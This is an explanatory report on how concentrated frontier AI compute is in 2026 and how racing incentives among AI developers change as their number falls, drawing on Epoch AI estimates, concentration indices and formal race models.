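# What happens to frontier AI development as fewer actors hold the compute

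## What it means for the number of frontier actors to fall

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Only a handful of organisations can build them, mainly because the work takes an enormous number of specialised chips. That number of organisations could fall if a developer ran out of money, merged with a rival or chose to stop, or if a government took over all frontier development. People who study AI governance disagree about what would follow. The remaining developers might slow down because they had fewer competitors to fear, or speed up to take the departed developer's place. The outcome depends on more than the number of developers, because the departed developer's chips might disappear, sit unused or go to a competitor.

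### What compute is for

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly AI chips in data centres, that developers use to research, train and run AI models. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

Training is the best-known use of compute. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text and other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. So far, models have improved as developers gave them more parameters and data. The number of calculations grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, needs about a hundred times as many.

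Yet the training run that produces the released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), basic research and similar work. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax) of research and development compute spending. The sample is small and the figures measure dollars rather than computation, but the three companies differ enough in size and country that the pattern is probably not specific to OpenAI.

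Responding to users, which developers call inference, also takes compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its roughly one billion users and everything else. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference. OpenAI's compute for all uses grew from roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. A developer with one million could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

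Many chips can do more than one of these jobs, so a developer that rents extra capacity to serve its customers may be able to move other chips back to research, even if it never trains models on the rented ones.

### Owners, users and states

A frontier actor is a company or state project with enough compute to train models close to the best in existence. It doesn't have to own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their frontier laboratories get only part of the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts its estimate for Google from the company's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and reports that Meta uses many of its chips to choose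 the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

A government can have authority over both the chip owners and the developers on its territory, through licences, export rules or emergency powers, without having a frontier model itself. It becomes a frontier actor only if it runs its own project to build one.

The number of frontier actors depends on whether one counts the companies that use the compute or the companies that own it. If a developer that rents its chips fails, the number of users falls but the number of owners stays the same. A merger between two cloud providers leaves one fewer owner, though every frontier developer may still be in business.

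### Three fates of the freed compute

Suppose five developers each use one million H100-equivalents and one of them leaves. Its compute can disappear, sit idle, or go to the remaining four, either split evenly or all to one of them.

| The fifth developer's chips | Compute in use | Held by each remaining developer | Largest share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappear | 4 million | 1 million | 25% |
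| Stand idle | 4 million, with 1 million in reserve | 1 million | 25% |
| Pass to the four evenly | 5 million | 1.25 million | 25% |
| Pass to one rival | 5 million | 2 million for one, 1 million for the others | 40% |

The number of developers falls from five to four in every row. The top three rows also have identical shares, so a concentration index based only on shares, such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of the squared percentage shares), is the same for all three. But an even transfer increases each survivor's compute by a quarter, while a disappearance doesn't increase it.

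Idle compute, unlike vanished compute, can be switched back on, so the survivors have to account for the developer's return or a sale to one of them. But the idle compute quickly matters less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025. If the four survivors kept up that rate, the idle million would equal a quarter of one survivor's compute after a year and a sixteenth after two.

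In an intermediate case, the chips are still used, but for something other than frontier models, such as Meta's advertising systems. They are unavailable for frontier development for now, but a frontier developer could still bid for them later.

### How the number can fall

Bankruptcy is the most obvious way for the number of frontier actors to fall, and it is unlikely to make compute disappear. If the bankrupt developer rented its chips, their owners will look for another tenant. If it owned them, its creditors will want to sell or lease them. Whoever ends up with a data centre has a strong reason to keep it running, because the construction money is already spent and the main running cost is electricity. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that one such facility would bring its owner $3 billion to $4 billion a year in rent, of which more than $2.5 billion would be cash profit.

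That facility is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and its history is the closest example so far of a frontier developer retreating. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, built it. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, after reportedly using less than half of the Colossus capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. In May, SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic and moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. The price was $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), far above the analyst's figure. Google followed as a tenant, with payments starting in October. In August, Musk renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". By November,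 these rents made up more than half of SpaceX's income (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

SpaceX still develops Grok, so the number of frontier actors has not fallen. But compute that had stood partly idle went to two stronger rivals, which has probably raised the total in use by frontier developers. Constantin, drawing on Bloomberg, describes delays in the links between Colossus 1 and SpaceX's other data centres and a mismatch of chip types. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) attributes the lease partly to the mix of chips, which made the site poorly suited to training Grok, and notes that Anthropic meant to use it mainly for inference. A transfer of a million H100-equivalents may therefore add less than a million to the new user's training capacity. SpaceX may not remain the only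 company to lease compute to a rival, since Meta was in talks by July to lease compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to reports relayed by Fortune (2026).

When two frontier developers merge, one's compute, staff and know-how pass to a rival. The bottom row of the table shows the result in the example with five developers. A merger between a frontier developer and another kind of company leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged. The deal between xAI and SpaceX, which wasn't a frontier developer, was a merger of this kind. It valued the pair at $1.25 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*.

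A government could also merge all the developers in its territory into a single project, which would take over their compute. That would leave one developer in the country, while other countries' projects would continue. Public debate over state control was well under way in 2026. Ackerman argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and the R Street Institute argued against it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Davidson and Hadshar, who examine a merger of all Western projects, expect the pooled compute to speed up development, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to slow it down. They don't claim to know which effect is larger.

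Under a licence or a compute limit, what happens to the chips depends on how legislators word the rule. If a licensing rule only bars a developer from training frontier models, rivals can rent its chips. A ceiling on how much any one developer may use prevents this. If the ceiling in the example is one million, none of the four remaining developers can take the fifth's chips, which must then stand idle or do other work. Only an order to dismantle chips removes compute altogether. Recent proposals take a different approach. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the plans California unveiled in November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. Such a shutdown would leave chips idle, at least for a while.

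The last way the number can fall is through a lasting pause by one developer. A pause is the extreme form of pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than one could. A developer that stops training can keep serving customers with its existing models, so a good part of its compute stays in use. If it owns the chips, it can decide what to do with the rest. If it rents them, it must keep paying for idle chips or give them up, in which case their owner will probably offer them to a competitor. As of late 2026, none of the three best-known developers had stopped for good. The November issue of Zvi's newsletter, *AI #195*, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

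### Racing, stability, contestability and reversibility

Racing means developing faster than the actors would jointly choose, because each gains by being ahead of the others. Two laboratories might each prefer that both test their new models for six months, but release them after three because each expects the other to. Davidson and Hadshar worry that this incentive could be strong enough to make projects neglect safety.

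A field is stable if one actor's exit, entry or slowdown does not set off further changes in the number of actors or their speed. If one of a town's three bakeries closes, the trade is stable if the other two carry on as before, but not if they open earlier and earlier to win the closed bakery's customers until one of them closes too.

Contestability is how easily a newcomer can enter a field, or a laggard can catch up, without the leaders' consent. A street corner with one food van is contestable if any other van may park there tomorrow. A town's water supply is not, because a newcomer would have to lay a second set of pipes. In AI, a newcomer has to obtain the chips, but it can skip some of the expensive experiments by learning from the leaders which ideas work.

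Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost a concentration can be undone. SpaceX's contract with Google ends in June 2029, and the customers can leave before then, so the compute could return to the supplier. Two laboratories that had merged their staff, code and data centres would be much harder to separate.

These properties can change independently. Suppose three firms each release a new model every twelve months. One cuts the interval to nine, the others match it, and a year later all three are at six. The pace of releases has doubled, although no firm has entered or left. Easy entry, or high contestability, can even contribute to this kind of acceleration. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, and concludes that companies can't keep a market advantage without continuing to improve. That pressure benefits customers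 but makes the leaders less likely to slow down.

### Two opposing intuitions

Many people expect fewer actors to mean less racing. A developer with two rivals has fewer competitors that might overtake it than one with four, so it risks less by slowing down. Agreement should also be easier, because three developers form only three pairs that have to trust or check each other, while five form ten. If only one project remained, the only racing left would be between teams inside it, as Davidson and Hadshar point out.

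Having fewer developers could also make frontier AI development less safe. A developer with two rivals can watch both closely and respond to every move, while one with four might let a single rival's progress pass. Each remaining developer also has more at stake, because the winner gets a larger share of the market, and perhaps of political power. Fewer independent organisations have the expertise to expose a competitor's malpractice. Competition can improve safety as well as weaken it, for instance when developers publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and with fewer rivals there would be less pressure to do so.

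Formal models of races make these intuitions more exact, but how far each one applies also depends on what happens to the freed compute. If the compute disappears, the survivors have one fewer rival and no extra compute to speed them up, which is the most favourable case for the hopeful view. If it all passes to one survivor, that developer has a longer lead. Writing about the United States and China, Davidson and Hadshar argue that a longer lead lets the leader slow down later, though the other side may speed up in response. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising Western development would probably do net harm, mainly by concentrating power. However, they are comparing several projects with one, and a fall from five companies to four or three would still leave every survivor with a rival.

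## How concentrated frontier compute is in 2026

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The five developers known to use the most compute for frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (xAI's name since its merger with SpaceX) and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. The ownership figures are more reliable than the usage figures because chip sellers report their revenue, while most developers keep secret how much compute they use.

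### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that the five owners held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gave lower figures for the same companies, about two-thirds and about 60%. The level is therefore uncertain by several points, but both sets of figures show a similar rise. Google, the largest owner, holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, which Google designs itself, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

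Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer sold, mainly from revenue, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half splits, and Epoch AI checks their numbers against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For instance, the analysts' figures implied that Meta bought about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre output in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and all of Huawei's chips to China.

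This method has some weaknesses. Epoch AI assigns a data centre to the company that controls it, even when outside investors own part of it. It mostly counts a chip from when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before the chip is in use. The error ranges for different companies are correlated because they share the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, so two companies' ranges can overlap even when one almost certainly owns more.

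H100-equivalents compare chips only by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but running a model for many users at once also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of that inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak arithmetic, according to a Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An owner with many Blackwell chips therefore has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100-equivalents. The size of the difference is uncertain, because in a test with one large model, Kimi K3, a Blackwell system reached only about half the speed that Epoch AI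 had calculated.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the five American owners, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is about half a percent of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so even several times as many would add only a few percentage points to the Chinese share.

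In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on where chips are shipped. Customs records give a good idea of this because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States received 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, puts the American share at 60% to 63% between 2022 and 2024 and about 72% in 2025. These figures don't replace the 5% for China, since they cover a different period and count chips by location rather than owner, but like the ownership data, they show that compute was still concentrating in 2026.

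### Use

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover all the compute the five developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column gives each developer's share of the combined total, 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
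| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The quality of the evidence differs a lot from row to row. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing this power by what each type of chip and its server needs. It assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, shifted by a delay for installation. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million, close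 to the 1.74 million in the table.

The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that number, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Measured by power, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips.

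The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for another reason. Epoch AI knows roughly how much compute their parent companies own, but not how they divide it among the laboratories, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. DeepMind could have had much more compute than OpenAI or much less. SpaceXAI's range is narrow, probably because nearly all its chips were at two sites in Memphis that Epoch AI tracks.

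When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, Epoch AI counts that compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which didn't. This choice could change either estimate by 10% to 25%. The list covers only American developers, mainly because the researchers know the US industry better, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). They also believe that these five had the most compute of any developers.

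All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The medians in the table come to 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million, so the share was below half unless installation was slow. Epoch AI hasn't broken down the rest in detail, but likely users include smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems for video, biology or robotics. If a frontier developer leaves, the survivors could therefore bid for some of these chips as well as its own.

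The table is already out of date, because it predates Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, which holds around 300,000 H100-equivalents. The most recent evidence is on spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole of 2026. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative spending, since both companies spend more as the year goes on and Anthropic's rate is from the third quarter. Even so, the gap has clearly narrowed since 2025, and OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, at about 3x per year.

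### The index for the five developers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of squared percentage shares, so it gives large shares extra weight. The index is 10,000 when one actor holds 100%, and 4 × 625 = 2,500 when four actors hold 25% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of firms, which is four in the second case.

For the five developers, the squares are 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, which add up to about 2,220, the same concentration as 4.5 equal firms. This index is calculated from Epoch AI's medians, not published by Epoch AI, and covers only these five developers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Any five actors would exceed that mark, because the index for five can't go below 2,000. The developers' total is close to that minimum because they are fairly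 equal in size.

The errors in the table affect the index less than one might expect. If DeepMind's compute were at the top of its interval and the others' at their medians, the index would be about 2,450. If DeepMind's were at the bottom, its squared share would shrink but the others' would grow, so the index would again be about 2,220.

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares. Merging Meta's laboratory with SpaceXAI would add 2 × 16.3 × 10.0, or about 326 points, and bring the index to about 2,545. The next table compares this with several ways SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could leave.

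| Case | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | HHI | Equivalent number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI merge | 6.1 | 2,545 | 3.9 |
| SpaceXAI leaves, its compute disappears or stands idle | 5.5 | 2,617 | 3.8 |
| SpaceXAI leaves, its compute passes to Anthropic | 6.1 | 2,609 | 3.8 |
| SpaceXAI leaves, its compute passes to OpenAI | 6.1 | 2,790 | 3.6 |

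The index is almost the same whether SpaceXAI's compute disappears or goes to Anthropic, even though the transfer would make Anthropic the largest user of the five. Predicting how the remaining developers will behave also requires knowing the total compute in use and the gap between the top two developers.

The index also depends heavily on the total against which shares are measured. Measured against all 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025, OpenAI's share falls to about 11% and SpaceXAI's to about 4%, and the five developers contribute only about 325 points. On a similar worldwide basis, compute is so far much more concentrated among its owners than among the frontier developers who rent from them. Google owns about 25% and Meta 11% or 12%, which leaves about 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. However those three divide it, the five owners contribute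 between roughly 1,150 and 1,400 points.

### Concentration along the supply chain

The chip owners depend on a far smaller number of suppliers. Akimitsu calculates the index at each step from the finished model back to the raw materials. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, advanced packaging joins the two into a working AI chip, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits.

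| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (largest three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (largest three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, of Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
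| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML, of the Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The values are lower bounds because Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers listed individually in the data. In packaging, for example, the listed 90% share contributes 8,100 (90 squared), and the remaining 10% adds nothing. The cloud figure is an imperfect guide to who rents out AI chips because it is based on revenue from all cloud services.

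At the steep part of this gradient, frontier developers all depend on the same suppliers. A bankrupt developer's chips can go to a rival, but if TSMC's packaging plants stopped, no developer could get the new chips that its expansion plans assume, at any price. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law is little help at these steps because the concentrated suppliers are mostly in other countries, and that governments use export controls and industrial subsidies instead.

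The top row of the table is weaker evidence than the others. Akimitsu takes it from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. In July 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic. That traffic doesn't include people using ChatGPT on their phones or companies using models through a direct contract with a developer. Akimitsu warns that the figure is a snapshot of one platform, not a census.

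Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates a much higher index for the model inference market. The index fell from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and the Chinese company DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. OpenAI's 34% contributes 1,156 points, about as many as all the providers in Akimitsu's calculation combined. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated using the older American threshold of 2,500, but it is highly concentrated under the current threshold of 1,800. If Du's shares are closer to the truth, models are more concentrated than cloud services, which reverses the first step of Akimitsu's gradient. The extreme values for memory, packaging and lithography don't depend on Du's shares.

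One can also count models instead of customers. Akimitsu reports a developer-level index of only about 490 for 2025, based on how many frontier models each organisation released. This is a poor measure of compute, because a developer that releases six small models weighs more than one that releases a single very large one. Grouping releases by country gives about 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all of them came from the United States and China. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map who supplies, funds or works with whom. Its data can show that many developers depend on the same supplier, but not how much compute changes hands, and private deals are missing.

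These measures disagree partly because some track customers and others track compute. A developer can lose customers to cheap rivals and still add compute faster than anyone else. Du's index for the inference market more than halved between 2023 and 2026, while OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

### Could two developers end up with most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI worked out what would happen if their compute quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's had done, while the world total tripled. Their share would then grow by a third each year:

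$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

Their combined share would rise from 20% to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and then 84% in the fifth year. Epoch AI rounds this to about 80% within five years and calls it a naïve illustration, which is fair because small changes in the assumptions greatly change the result. If the two started from 15% instead of 20%, they would reach 63% after five years.

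The growth of the world total matters even more. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, the two developers would need about seven years to reach 80%. At the 2.6 times Li gives for the year to mid-2026, they would need a little over three. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) also points to slower growth than in the early boom, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

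Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. He predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two developers taking half of the additions by the end of 2027. A rapid rise is plausible because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so recent additions soon outweigh all older capacity. However, taking half of the additions cannot give the two developers more than half of the total, so Patel's forecast requires them to take well over half in 2028.

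The two leaders can't outgrow everyone else indefinitely. In the fifth year of Epoch AI's illustration, the world's compute triples and the leaders' compute quadruples, but the compute of all other users together grows by only 28%. Those other users include Google, Meta, every Chinese company and all the businesses outside frontier AI, and they would probably bid harder for chips long before then. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI made its projection, and it names the two leaders as the most likely cause.

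Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth at that point, investment in chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the leaders' growth slows but doesn't stop, because even on a constant budget they keep adding chips, and the chips keep improving.

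Investment has grown faster in 2026 than the rate of about 70% a year that Epoch AI assumed in May. The five big owners spent $230 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). If that money buys chips at close to the old prices, the world's total compute will grow faster too, and the leaders' share will rise more slowly unless they take most of the extra. The faster spending is also harder to sustain, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on such investment than their operations bring in and need outside capital to keep building at this rate.

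## How the incentive to race depends on the number of rivals

If OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute keeps growing, some other frontier developers may drop out. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how the number of developers affects the race between them. Each model specifies what the developers want, what they can choose and how a catastrophe could happen. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own, and compares the results for different numbers of developers.

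In most of these models, a developer that speeds up keeps the benefit of being ahead, but a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals. The developer therefore ignores the part of the risk that falls on others, which is called the hazard externality.

More rivals usually lead to more racing in most of the four models that vary the number of developers. This suggests that developers would race less as the field shrinks. But the result depends on how the risks from different developers combine, and on what happens to the compute of a developer that leaves.

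### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several developers trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

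A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

The calculation is easiest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose *n* developers have all chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse/µ*. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous by *ε*, which matters only if it wins. That happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε/n*. Gain and cost are equal when

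$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ/en*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With more rivals, a developer is less likely to be the one whose corner-cutting causes a disaster, but it gains just as much from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for developers that know only their own capability and for developers that know everyone's. The next table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 0.5.

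| What developers know | Weight of capability (*µ*) | Two developers | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 12% | 17% | 22% | 27% |

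In the fifth row, two developers are more dangerous than three, four or five. When developers know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, because the strong ones expect to win anyway. The winner is weak only if every developer is weak, which becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. At this level of enmity, two developers become more dangerous than three once *µ* passes about 2.7, when the probability of disaster has fallen to roughly 10%, and more dangerous than five once *µ* passes about 3.8, when it has fallen to roughly 5%. The exception therefore arises only where the risk in the model is fairly low.

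The version of the model in which every developer knows everyone's capability is probably the closest to reality, because frontier developers can test each other's released systems, although they keep unreleased ones secret. In this version, having fewer developers is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help.

The model's main weakness is that the race happens in one step. All developers choose their safety levels at once, so none can see a rival pull ahead and respond. The model also leaves out compute, so a remaining developer draws its capability from the same range whether or not it has taken over the chips of one that dropped out.

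Even so, one of the formulas suggests why it matters who gets the chips. When everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ/e* (up to 1), where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk of cutting its own precautions. The leader can therefore take more precautions if extra compute lengthens its lead, but fewer if the compute goes to the runner-up and narrows the gap.

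### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), does include resources. In it, developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each developer divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI.

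One paper finds that splitting the same pool of resources among more developers increases both the total amount they devote to speed and the conditional doom risk, the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe once somebody builds it.

A simpler contest shows why. Suppose the industry has 100 units of compute, divided equally among developers, and spends half of them on speed. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the compute spent on speed. With two developers, each spends 25 units on speed. If one of them moves one unit from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to 26/51, or 51%, a gain of one percentage point. With five developers, each spends 10 units on speed, and the same move raises a developer's chance from 20% to 11/51, or 21.6%, a gain of 1.6 points. The gain is larger with five developers because an added unit makes every unit already spent on speed count for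 less, and a smaller developer has fewer of those units.

A smaller developer also does less safety work, so cutting one unit of it may harm safety more. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the incentive to move faster outweighs this effect.

The paper also finds a critical market size, the number of developers below which each expects to gain from AGI. Above that number, developers keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

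To see how that can happen, suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, each developer is equally likely to win, and each loses 200 if doom occurs. With two developers and a 15% risk of doom, each expects 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 200, a gain of 12.5. With five developers and a 40% risk, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 200, a loss of 68. But a developer that quits while the other four carry on at the same risk expects to lose 80, because doom would still hit it and it has given up its chance of the prize, so it stays in. Dziuda gives the same reason in a University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy account of the paper (2026). This reasoning could explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about a technology and still rush to build it.

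*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating investment as an option that a firm can take up now or later. In its "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The prospect of a worse shared catastrophe doesn't reliably hold them back, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence. Well-designed legal liability can restrain them because it raises the cost of unsafe deployment for the firm responsible.

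The critical market size also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the conditional doom risk. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. This lowers the risk in a field below the critical size, because developers spend more on safety as well as speed, but raises it in a larger field. Discounting probably explains part of this. A developer that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon, but once extra resources have shortened the wait, it gains less from shortening it further and can spend more on safety. A developer that expects to lose from AGI wants it late, but when its rivals' extra resources bring AGI forward anyway, it has less delay left to preserve and more reason to try to win.

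Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than just restricting resources. The Harris School of Public Policy account also describes how an additional developer could make the race safer. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage its private competitors to be more careful.

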